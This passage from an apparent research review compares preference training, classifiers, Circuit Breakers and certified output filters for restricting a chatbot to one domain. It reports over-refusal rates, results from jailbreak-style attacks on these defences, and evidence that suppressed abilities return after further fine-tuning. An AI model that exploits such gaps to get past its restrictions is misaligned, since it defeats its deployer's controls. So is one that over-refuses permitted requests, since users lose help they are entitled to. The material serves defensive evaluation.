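| Circuit Breakers | 0.25 ± 0.18 | 10 ± 12 | 100 ± 0 | 79 ± 23 |
| SFT, then Circuit Breakers | 0.46 ± 0.24 | 7 ± 11 | 100 ± 0 | 54 ± 22 |

After DPO, the model refused every programming and mathematics problem, but it still answered almost half of the kinds of request it had not seen in training. SFT did worse on these unseen requests than the system prompt alone. The SFT model had apparently learned to refuse mathematics and programming specifically and to answer most other requests.

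SFT's answers scored much higher than DPO's, which scored slightly below those of the untrained model with the same system prompt. This is probably because SFT trains the model to reproduce the dataset's answers, and answers more similar to those score higher. DPO only has to make an answer more likely relative to the refusal, which it can do by making the refusal less likely. The gap in usefulness may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

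The probe was much better than DPO at catching unseen kinds of request, but it wrongly rejected 19% of allowed requests. The probe has no answer score because it doesn't change the model's answers.

The second test reversed the roles, with program execution and school mathematics allowed and the six other categories supplying the off-domain training prompts.

| Method | Answer score | Allowed requests declined | Trained off-domain kinds declined | Unseen kinds declined |
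| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | 0.15 ± 0.14 | 16 ± 22 | 33 ± 36 | 28 ± 22 |
| SFT | 0.26 ± 0.04 | 0 ± 0 | 99 ± 1 | 52 ± 25 |
| DPO | 0.23 ± 0.20 | 1 ± 1 | 100 ± 0 | 78 ± 28 |
| Probe | none given | 4 ± 5 | 100 ± 0 | 93 ± 11 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.14 ± 0.15 | 16 ± 22 | 100 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 |
| SFT, then Circuit Breakers | 0.27 ± 0.04 | 26 ± 11 | 100 ± 0 | 64 ± 22 |

In this test, DPO's answers were nearly as good as SFT's, and its refusal rate on unseen kinds of requests rose to 78%. The probe wrongly rejected only 4% of allowed requests, so it looks like the better choice here, at least for refusals. Adding Circuit Breakers to SFT raised the rate of wrongful refusals from zero to 26%.

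How much these differences matter depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a health chatbot receives 1,000 requests, of which 950 are about health and 50 are off-domain, half of them of kinds seen in training and half of unseen kinds. At the rates in the first table, the DPO model would wrongly refuse about 10 health questions and answer about 12 off-domain requests, while the probe would wrongly reject about 180 health questions and let through about 2 off-domain requests. At the rates in the second table, the DPO model would wrongly refuse about 10 health questions and answer about 6 off-domain requests, while the probe would wrongly reject about 38 and let through about 2. If most users ask about health, the probe's false rejections could easily do more harm than the off-domain answers it prevents.

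A deployer could reduce false rejections by raising the probe's threshold for rejecting a request, but the probe would then miss more off-domain requests. Yunis and colleagues report results at only one threshold. A fairer comparison would set the threshold so that the probe wrongly rejects 1% of allowed requests, as DPO does, and then measure how many unseen kinds of request the probe catches.

### Varied prompts, more data and larger models

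Off-domain training prompts can't cover everything users might ask, so Yunis and colleagues tested how much the variety of these prompts matters. They increased the number of off-domain categories while keeping the total at 2,048 prompts. With sentiment analysis as the domain, Circuit Breakers did better than SFT when there were few categories and worse when there were many. With summarisation as the domain, DPO and the probe also did well on unseen categories when there was little variety. DPO generally improved with more variety, while Circuit Breakers got worse.

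The paper concludes that SFT works best when the off-domain examples are varied. The two larger tests support this for answer quality but not for refusals, because DPO refused more requests of unseen kinds than SFT in both. SFT refused 28% of these requests in the first test, which had two off-domain categories, and 52% in the second, which had six. DPO's refusal rate rose from 54% to 78%. The target domain also changed between the tests, so variety may not be the only cause of these increases. The ± values in the second test are large enough that the ranking of SFT and DPO is somewhat uncertain.

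The amount of data mattered less. Most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 training prompts, though DPO tended to improve with more prompts and needed more to do well on program execution. DPO also improved when LoRA had more weights to train. The results of Circuit Breakers changed sharply with small changes in the number of training steps.

In a comparison of Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, the larger models generally did better. The probe did poorly on the smaller ones, perhaps because their internal states are harder for a small classifier to separate. A deployer using a very small model may therefore need a different kind of classifier.

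### Narrow domains

To test narrower domains, Yunis and colleagues allowed one task in a category, such as summarising news, and treated the category's other tasks as off-domain. All the trained methods learned to refuse or reject these near-misses when the training data included them. When the data left them out, Circuit Breakers, SFT followed by Circuit Breakers, and the probe handled them better than SFT or DPO.

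This suggests that DPO training on tax questions and recipes won't teach the health chatbot to refuse veterinary questions. The training data has to include some veterinary questions too.

When the only off-domain training prompts for news summarisation were near-misses (other kinds of summarisation), the DPO model still refused unrelated requests quite well, while both versions of Circuit Breakers did very poorly. With sentiment analysis, DPO trained only on near-misses refused unrelated requests less well, and adding near-misses to its training data lowered its answer quality. Deployers should therefore test near-misses and unrelated requests separately.

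### Changes inside the model and resistance to attack

Yunis and colleagues also compared the internal state at each token before and after training. DPO and SFT changed the states only near the end of the prompt, whereas Circuit Breakers changed them throughout the part they examined. For unseen kinds of request, all the changes were smaller, and the DPO and SFT changes were mostly in the deeper layers.

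They suggest that this leaves DPO and SFT with gaps for attackers to exploit. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The SFT and DPO losses depend on the probabilities of responses, and a model picks the first token of its response at the end of the prompt, so these losses put little pressure on the model to change its internal states much before that point. The Circuit Breakers loss acts on the internal states directly. This difference between the losses could by itself produce the different patterns, whether or not the patterns affect how easy a model is to attack.

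Yunis and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by trying several attacks on Mistral in which the user controls only the text of the request. The system prompt and SFT were the weakest defences. DPO usually did better, but its results varied widely between tasks, and it refused some allowed requests. The probe was strong but again rejected too many allowed requests. Circuit Breakers, alone or after SFT, gave the best balance overall. None of the methods came close to stopping every attack.

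When the domain was summarisation, for example, DPO was worse than the probe and both versions of Circuit Breakers at refusing off-domain requests under attack. The researchers had the resources to test the most elaborate attack on only ten prompts per category, so those results are less certain than the rest.

Yunis and colleagues tested a probe that classifies a request before the model answers it. The probe was among the hardest methods to circumvent, although they describe such systems in their introduction as brittle and easy to circumvent. Because Circuit Breakers is so difficult to tune, they recommend starting with SFT or a probe unless the off-domain examples lack variety.

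### How far the results apply

The models have seven or eight billion weights at most and date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may generalise better from the same training.

A domain defined by tasks also differs from one defined by subject. Summarising a news article and judging its tone are different tasks on the same text, so the model can use the instructions to tell them apart. To recognise that a question about a dog's medicine is off-domain, a health chatbot has to identify the question's subject. Instructions in Super-NaturalInstructions also follow a fairly regular format, unlike real users' requests.

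The figures for unseen kinds depend on only two categories in the larger tests. One of them, Alpaca, is a doubtful example because it is a general collection and probably includes some requests for stories or summaries, which the first test allowed. Answering those would be correct, which might explain part of the gap between DPO's 54% in the first test and 78% in the second.

Yunis and colleagues also used a single refusal sentence and didn't test ORPO or VALID. They didn't test DPO after SFT either, which matters because trainers usually run SFT before DPO, as Mu and colleagues did.

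### Refusing what the model doesn't know

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same template of answers and refusals for a different purpose in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, a study that includes ORPO. They trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

The researchers asked the model each question ten times and counted the question as known if at least 70% of the answers were correct. The training pairs ranked the correct answer above a refusal for known questions, and a refusal above the model's most confident wrong answer for unknown ones. The researchers used 20,000 pairs, about 60% for known questions, and applied both DPO and ORPO after SFT. The table shows results, in per cent, on 3,000 new questions without worked examples in the prompt.

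| Training | Correct answers, 7B | Unknown questions refused, 7B | Correct answers, 13B | Unknown questions refused, 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8 | 5 | 49.9 | 11 |
| SFT | 34.4 | 82 | 34.4 | 98 |
| SFT, then DPO | 51.9 | 14 | 50.2 | 17 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 45.9 | 35 | 45.8 | 51 |

SFT made the models refuse most unknown questions but also many they could have answered. DPO restored the correct answers and removed most of the refusals. ORPO was in between. Yunis and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their tests, models trained with DPO refused more off-domain requests than those trained with SFT.

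The boundary between known and unknown questions is probably harder to learn here because, like near-misses, the two kinds look much alike. A question about a familiar bird resembles one about an obscure bird. The fixed refusal was also the dispreferred response in most of the pairs. If the model can't easily tell known questions from unknown ones, training against the refusal on known questions will also make the model less likely to refuse unknown ones.

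With worked examples in the prompt, ORPO gave the larger model the highest combined share of correct answers and justified refusals, at 76.6%, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 67.3% for SFT. Without the examples, SFT was highest at 73.5%, so no method was best in both settings. The experiment doesn't test domain restriction, because a question whose answer the model doesn't know may still be one the deployer wants it to answer.

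### Better decisions with worse wording

Research on safety training shows another way refusal rates can mislead. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. They used 3,000 machine-translated preference pairs that people had corrected, then repeated the training with 7,000 uncorrected pairs added. Another language model, Gemini, judged the responses to 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests.

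By this measure, every model, including the untrained one, handled all the harmful requests safely, but the other results differed considerably. Refusal quality, scored from 0 to 1, measures the language of the responses to harmful requests.

| Training | Harmless requests wrongly refused (%) | Refusal quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.6 | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected pairs | 40.5 | 0.238 |
| SFT, then DPO, corrected pairs | 11.0 | 0.023 |
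| SFT, all pairs | 24.5 | 0.350 |
| SFT, then DPO, all pairs | 11.0 | 0.036 |

DPO greatly reduced wrongful refusals, but the language of the refusals became very poor. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the poor language to the DPO loss, which rewards the model for preferring one response to another but does not directly reward good writing.

The example responses suggest that part of the improvement may have come from DPO undoing much of what SFT had taught, including the tendency to refuse harmless requests. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the untrained model and both DPO models wrote confused text about the shop instead of refusing. The judge apparently counted such responses as safe because they gave no harmful help. The DPO models are also close to the untrained model on both measures in the table.

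Song and colleagues' DPO models were also closer to the untrained model than to the SFT model. Anyone who uses DPO after SFT should therefore compare the result with both earlier versions and read a sample of its responses.

The Hausa results concern safety, and they cover only one language and one model. Yunis and colleagues also point out that a domain-restricted model should refuse almost everything outside a small set of requests, whereas a safety-trained model should answer most requests and refuse only a small set. Still, a health service that operates in several languages could produce unreadable refusals without noticing, because string matching or a simple judge may not detect them.

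### Prompts in other languages and for small models

The tests of system prompts by Lei and colleagues also covered Chinese and Hindi. Mistral (24B) refused 76.4% of disguised off-domain questions in English and 96.8% in Hindi, but its answer rate on in-domain questions fell from 73.1% to 49.0%, so it seems to have become more reluctant to answer anything in Hindi. Qwen-3 (235B) raised its refusal rate on disguised questions from 28.7% to 61.6% and still answered 97.6% of in-domain ones, so a higher refusal rate in another language doesn't always mean that a model has become more reluctant overall.

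Small models can misapply refusal instructions even in one language. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that small models told to refuse legal questions if the supplied documents were insufficient often refused even when the documents contained the answer. Without the instruction, they almost always answered when the documents were sufficient, but they no longer refused reliably when the documents were not. The paper proposes DPO to teach models to tell the two cases apart.

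Activation steering, another option, adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal states while it runs, so it needs neither a longer prompt nor new weights. Lei and colleagues found that it helped little. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports a better balance between correct and excessive refusals than its baselines, but for models that process both images and text. The two results may not conflict, since they come from different models and tests.

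*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) attributes Circuit Breakers' low rate of excessive refusals in a safety test partly to the method sometimes suppressing an answer without refusing. A test that looks only for refusals would miss a harmless request that received a useless reply.

### No direct test against an output filter

No published experiment appears to compare DPO or ORPO, on the same domain task, with a filter that rejects out-of-domain outputs. The experiment with the probe comes closest, but the probe filters requests rather than outputs.

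Results from separate studies can't fill this gap because their tests differ. VALID rejected 99% of SQuAD answers, but it only had to separate medical text from general knowledge, in answers taken from datasets. DPO's rejection rate was 54% for unseen kinds of request in the first of the larger tests, where the model had to distinguish between kinds of task and was scored on its own responses.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares DPO with test-time sampling, but on formal reasoning, where a program can check the answers. In a separate comparison of SFT and DPO on models with four billion weights, both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while DPO alone solved another 25 and SFT alone another 8. DPO mainly made the model solve problems more consistently. If domain training works similarly, it will mostly increase how often a model gives refusals it could already produce, and a filter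 that draws several responses could find some of the same refusals without training.

A direct test could take one health chatbot, train one copy with DPO and another with ORPO, and wrap the original in VALID. Researchers would adjust all three systems until they declined the same share of health questions, then compare how many answers to tax questions, veterinary questions and disguised requests reached the user.

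## Guarantees, running costs and using both methods together

VALID can limit the probability of a response for every prompt because its bound does not depend on the prompt. A trained model has no comparable limit, because the probabilities it assigns all depend on the prompt.

### Why a trained model has no certificate

To certify the trained health chatbot against a particular tax answer, the deployer would need to know how probable that answer is under the worst possible prompt. Nobody knows how to compute this for a large language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token prompts. A prompt that tells the model to repeat a sentence can also bring that sentence's probability close to 1. The only certificate Emde and colleagues know of for a general model is the trivial one, that the probability is at most 1.

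DPO changes the model's behaviour on the prompts in the training pairs, and on other prompts only as far as the model generalises. Test results are similarly limited to the kind of prompts tested. If the chatbot declines all of 3,000 randomly chosen tax questions, the deployer can be 95% confident that it answers fewer than about one in 1,000 questions of that kind, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But attackers don't choose their prompts at random, so this result is weak evidence about how the chatbot will respond to the prompts they find.

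*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning also cannot fully eliminate any response. A language model converts its next-token scores into probabilities with a function that never returns zero, so any response the original model could give keeps some probability after SFT, PPO or DPO. Many systems ignore very unlikely tokens when they sample, which can make a response impossible after one prompt, but another prompt may make the same tokens likely. VALID's bounds aren't zero either, but they hold for all prompts.

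### Whether training removes an ability or suppresses it

If training only suppresses the chatbot's ability to give tax advice, a prompt or later training might bring it back. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this question for toxic language in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

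Lee and colleagues had identified neurons that made toxic words more likely. Each of these neurons has a key vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the model's internal state, and a value vector, which it adds to that state. DPO made many small changes elsewhere in the model that shifted the internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less, but barely changed their key and value vectors. When the researchers multiplied the key vectors of just seven neurons by ten, the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

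In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found this explanation incomplete. They examined four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their activity levels after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across a very large number of neurons, although nearly half of all the neurons shifted towards toxicity. The value vectors still hardly changed, so the later work corrects the explanation but supports the view that DPO leaves most of the original model in place.

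Toxicity is largely a matter of style, whereas tax advice requires knowledge. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used DPO and other methods to make two models with three billion weights forget facts about celebrities. They then trained the models further, either on some of the forgotten facts or on 1,000 unrelated instructions. The table shows the DPO models' accuracy, in per cent, on forgotten facts that were not in the later training data.

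| Stage | Llama-3.2 | Qwen-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before forgetting | 91.9 | 78.8 |
| After DPO | 0 | 0 |
| After retraining on 10% of the forgotten facts | 31.6 | 47.6 |
| After retraining on 30% of the forgotten facts | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| After training on unrelated instructions | 15.3 | 36.4 |

The researchers stopped the forgetting stage when accuracy reached 33%, apparently the level of random guessing. Results near or below that level are therefore weak evidence of recovery. The figures from 46.7% to 58.8% are stronger evidence that DPO had hidden some of the facts instead of erasing them.

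*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to domain restriction. The model generates varied text, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards giving every token the same probability, while SFT on medical instructions preserves its medical answers. The method needs no list of forbidden subjects. If the trained model's predictions for a request are close to uniform, the system returns a fixed refusal.

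With OLMo-2 (7B), this reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 71.3% to 0.4%, while average accuracy on four medical tests fell only from 50.6% to 47.5%. Accuracy on an easy science test fell from 76.3% to 47.9%, which is still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the general requests that the method failed to block concerned health or biology, so near-misses are a problem for this method too.

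The method also blocked nearly all the harmful requests in the paper's jailbreak tests. But after Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned a model on just 400 general instructions, about 40% of attacks succeeded. They concluded that the harmful abilities had been suppressed, not fully erased.

A subject is harder to teach to a model that never learned it than to one that learned and then unlearned it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text it took to bring their biology performance up to normal. A model that had learned biology and then unlearned it with a method called RMU needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without articles on related fields either needed 92 million. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing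 a subject during the original training, as well as leaving out documents about it, makes the subject even harder to teach later. A deployer who adapts an existing model can't use either approach, because both change how the model is first trained.

Later training does not always undo earlier changes. In one experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models given a substantial amount of harmless further training did not go back to behaving as they had before post-training.

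These experiments suggest that the knowledge behind the tax advice is probably still in the chatbot. They don't show that a prompt would recover the advice, because a user who can only type requests can't edit neurons or retrain the chatbot. Further fine-tuning might recover it, so the deployer should repeat the off-domain tests whenever it fine-tunes the chatbot again, for example on new medical guidance. If the deployer publishes the weights, it should expect that others can remove the restriction.

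### What training alone can't match

Kim and colleagues asked whether training can enforce a strict rule while otherwise leaving the model unchanged. Let a(y) be the original model's probability of a response, and let b(y) be 1 if the response satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Their ideal distribution is

g(y) = a(y) × b(y) / Z

where Z is the total probability of all acceptable responses. This is what a perfect filter produces if it keeps drawing until it accepts a response, and it is also the limit of DPO's ideal optimum as β approaches 0.

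Simply banning unwanted tokens during generation gives a different mix of replies from filtering finished ones. Suppose a model starts half its replies with "Well" and half with "Sorry". It uses a banned word in 90% of the replies that start with "Well" and in none that start with "Sorry". A filter that rejects replies containing the word keeps 55% of all replies, made up of 5% that start with "Well" and 50% that start with "Sorry", so about 9% of the accepted replies start with "Well". If the system instead blocks the word during generation, half the replies still start with "Well".

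Their first theorem concerns models that generate text token by token, with a computing time per token that grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. All standard language models meet this condition. Under the theorem, for some of these models and some rules that are quick to check, no model of this kind can match the ideal distribution exactly. The result depends on P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

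To prove it, Kim and colleagues imagine a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions. The ideal distribution then contains only solvable puzzles. A model that matched it exactly would give unsolvable puzzles zero probability, so one could quickly tell from its token probabilities whether any puzzle has a solution, which would contradict the conjecture.

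For a chatbot, the theorem is less relevant than the fact that fine-tuning never reduces a response's probability to exactly zero. The theorem does not show that training can never satisfy a strict rule, since a system that always returns the same harmless sentence satisfies the rule, although it is useless. The theorem also does not show that health questions are one of the impossible cases.

### Training a model to pass the filter

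The solution that Kim and colleagues propose, GUARD, trains a model a′ to approximate the ideal distribution, then draws from it until a response satisfies the rule. If g′ is the distribution of the accepted responses and A is the share of draws accepted, then

KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) − ln A

The left side measures how far the trained model is from the ideal. The right side is the sum of the distortion that remains after filtering and a term that grows as the filter accepts fewer draws. Neither term can be negative, so better training limits both by lowering their total. For example, if the left side is 2 and the filter accepts 25% of draws, the second term is 1.39 and the remaining distortion is 0.61. When the left side is 2, the acceptance rate is always at least e⁻², or about 14%.

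Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two rules that the original models rarely satisfied.

| Rule | Original model | Accepted before training | Accepted after training | Average draws, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 30-token text must contain "amazing" | Gemma-2B | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 and 2.4 |
| A story with a negative opening must end very positively | GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 and 3.3 |

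They trained with distributional policy gradient, which draws samples from the current model and moves it towards the ideal distribution. SFT on accepted samples from the original model worked less well, partly because so few samples passed. They got the best results by starting with a prompt that asked for the desired output, which gave training more accepted samples from the beginning. They didn't test training the model with DPO.

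A prompt alone also raised the acceptance rate, but the accepted texts were less varied. In the first test, the average similarity between samples was 0.488 with prompting, compared with 0.372 for the trained model and 0.365 for the ideal distribution. The prompted model also tended to put "amazing" near the beginning. Filtering guarantees that every accepted text follows the rule, but those texts can still be unnatural.

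If b depends only on the response, no prompt can make GUARD return a response that b rejects. But this guarantee doesn't cover b's errors. If b is a topic classifier that misclassifies some tax advice as health advice, GUARD can return that advice, with no limit on how often.

A health chatbot would gain less from GUARD than these experiments might suggest. Most of its answers to health questions should already pass a good filter. For a tax question, it can abstain instead of drawing responses until one is acceptable. Training would mainly reduce wasted draws and make refusals more helpful.

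### The cost of training and filtering

The deployer pays for training once per domain, and again whenever the domain changes. The cost of training includes writing and checking the pairs, trying different settings and testing the result. Filtering adds to the cost of every request.

Suppose the filter rejects each draw with probability f and the system makes at most T draws. It makes a second draw with probability f, a third with probability f², and so on. The expected number of draws is therefore

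1 + f + f² + … + f^(T−1) = (1 − f^T) / (1 − f)

and the system abstains with probability f^T. With T = 5, this gives:

| Rejection probability f | Average draws | Requests with no accepted response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.00003% |
| 0.15 | 1.18 | 0.008% |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 3.1% |
| 0.99 | 4.90 | 95.1% |

Off-domain requests need more draws each than health requests. If 950 of every 1,000 requests are about health, with f = 0.05, and 50 are off-domain, with f = 0.99, the health requests need about 1,000 draws and the off-domain requests about 245, so 5% of the traffic uses about a fifth of the draws. If training makes the model refuse nearly all off-domain requests and the filter accepts those refusals, these requests need only about 50 draws, most of them much shorter than a full tax answer.

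The formula assumes that draws are independent and that every request of a given kind has the same f, but VALID's results with five draws suggest otherwise. In the extreme case, the filter would always reject answers to 5% of health questions and never reject answers to the rest. The average f would still be 0.05, but the system would make 1.2 draws on average and abstain on 5% of health questions. A deployer should therefore measure abstentions directly.

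Scoring a response with VALID takes roughly 2% of the computation needed to generate it, because the medical guide model is much smaller than Llama-3-8B. Waiting time may matter more. VALID can accept or reject only a complete response, so the user can't read the answer as the model writes it, and each rejection adds another wait unless the system generates several responses in parallel.

GUARD's training can quickly save more samples than it uses. Kim and colleagues compared methods on the "amazing" task with a training budget of 800,000 samples. The trained model needs about 432 fewer samples per accepted text, so it makes up for the training samples after about 1,850 texts, ignoring the compute used to update the weights. Training would save far less for a health chatbot that already needs only 1.05 samples per question.

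Changing the domain also takes work with a filter. VALID needs text from the new domain, a new guide model and a new threshold. A classifier that reads the system prompt, like the one Chua and colleagues built, may need only an edited prompt and retesting.

### Running a trained model inside VALID

VALID's proof holds for any model L, including one trained on preferences. If the deployer keeps k, T and the guide model the same, training L cannot loosen the bound.

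Training can still change how many good answers the filter rejects. If training makes L more confident in its health answers, L's probability for each answer rises. The guide model's probability may stay the same, which would raise the ratio of L's probability to the guide model's. Suppose L's typical probability per token rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the guide model's stays at 0.05. The log ratio per token then rises from 3.0 to about 3.6. With k = 3.3, the filter accepted these answers before training and rejects them afterwards. Raising k to 3.6 would let the filter accept them again, but it would loosen the bound on a 100-token response by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

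This is an inference from the formula, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. Some results reported earlier are consistent with it, such as the less varied responses that Hong and colleagues found after ORPO. But training could have the opposite effect if it moved L's style closer to the guide model's.

A deployer could measure the effect as follows:

1. Sample answers to the same held-out health questions from L before and after preference training.
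2. Record the average log-probability per token under L and under the guide model separately, then compare the false rejection rates at the original k.
3. Fine-tune the guide model on the new model's in-domain answers, as Emde and colleagues did with their original L, and repeat the comparison.
4. Choose k for each version so that all have the same domain certificate on the out-of-domain test set, then compare false rejections and abstentions again.

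If L's probabilities rise and the guide model's don't change, greater confidence is the likely cause. If the guide model's probabilities fall, the trained model's responses have probably shifted to a style that the guide model rates as unlikely, and the third step may help. The deployer should calculate L's probabilities with the chatbot's sampling settings, because the proof depends on the system's actual probability of drawing each response.

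The guide model may reject refusals unless its training text includes some. If the chatbot uses one fixed refusal, the system can instead accept that exact sentence unchecked, because it is harmless after any prompt.

The deployer also has to test the combined system on near-misses to find its true error rate, because multiplying the separate failure rates assumes that the errors are independent. If a trained model answered 46% of unfamiliar off-domain requests and a filter missed 1% of off-domain answers, independent errors would let through 0.46%. But a near-miss, such as a question about medicine for a dog, may confuse both the model and the filter, so the true rate could be higher.

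### Choosing an arrangement

A system prompt may be enough when an occasional off-topic answer does little harm, as with a shop's cooking assistant. If testing shows too many off-topic answers, preference training is a reasonable next step for a deployer with varied examples and a domain that rarely changes. The training adds little to the cost of each request and can make refusals more helpful. It is a poor defence against determined attackers, since no method that Yunis and colleagues tested stopped every attack.

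A health service that must keep certain answers rare under any prompt needs an output filter with a certificate. It should decide the highest acceptable probability for each forbidden response, set k to meet that limit, and measure false rejections on its own patients' questions. Preference training can then reduce wasted draws and improve refusals, provided the service recalibrates the filter afterwards. If the false rejection rate is too high, the service needs a better guide model or a looser certificate, because more preference training won't strengthen the bound.

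Training each domain into the weights would be slow and expensive for a company that launches a new assistant every week. Such a company would do better to train one model to follow many system prompts, as Mu and colleagues did, and combine it with a classifier that also reads the system prompt. Each new assistant would still need its own tests, especially with near-misses.

A deployer without access to the weights can use prompts, including reminders like those Lei and colleagues tested, and separate classifiers for requests and responses. It may still be able to use VALID if the provider returns the probability of every token in the response. Otherwise, it can check responses with its own classifier and return only those that pass, but it will have no guaranteed upper limit on how often users receive forbidden answers that the classifier misses.
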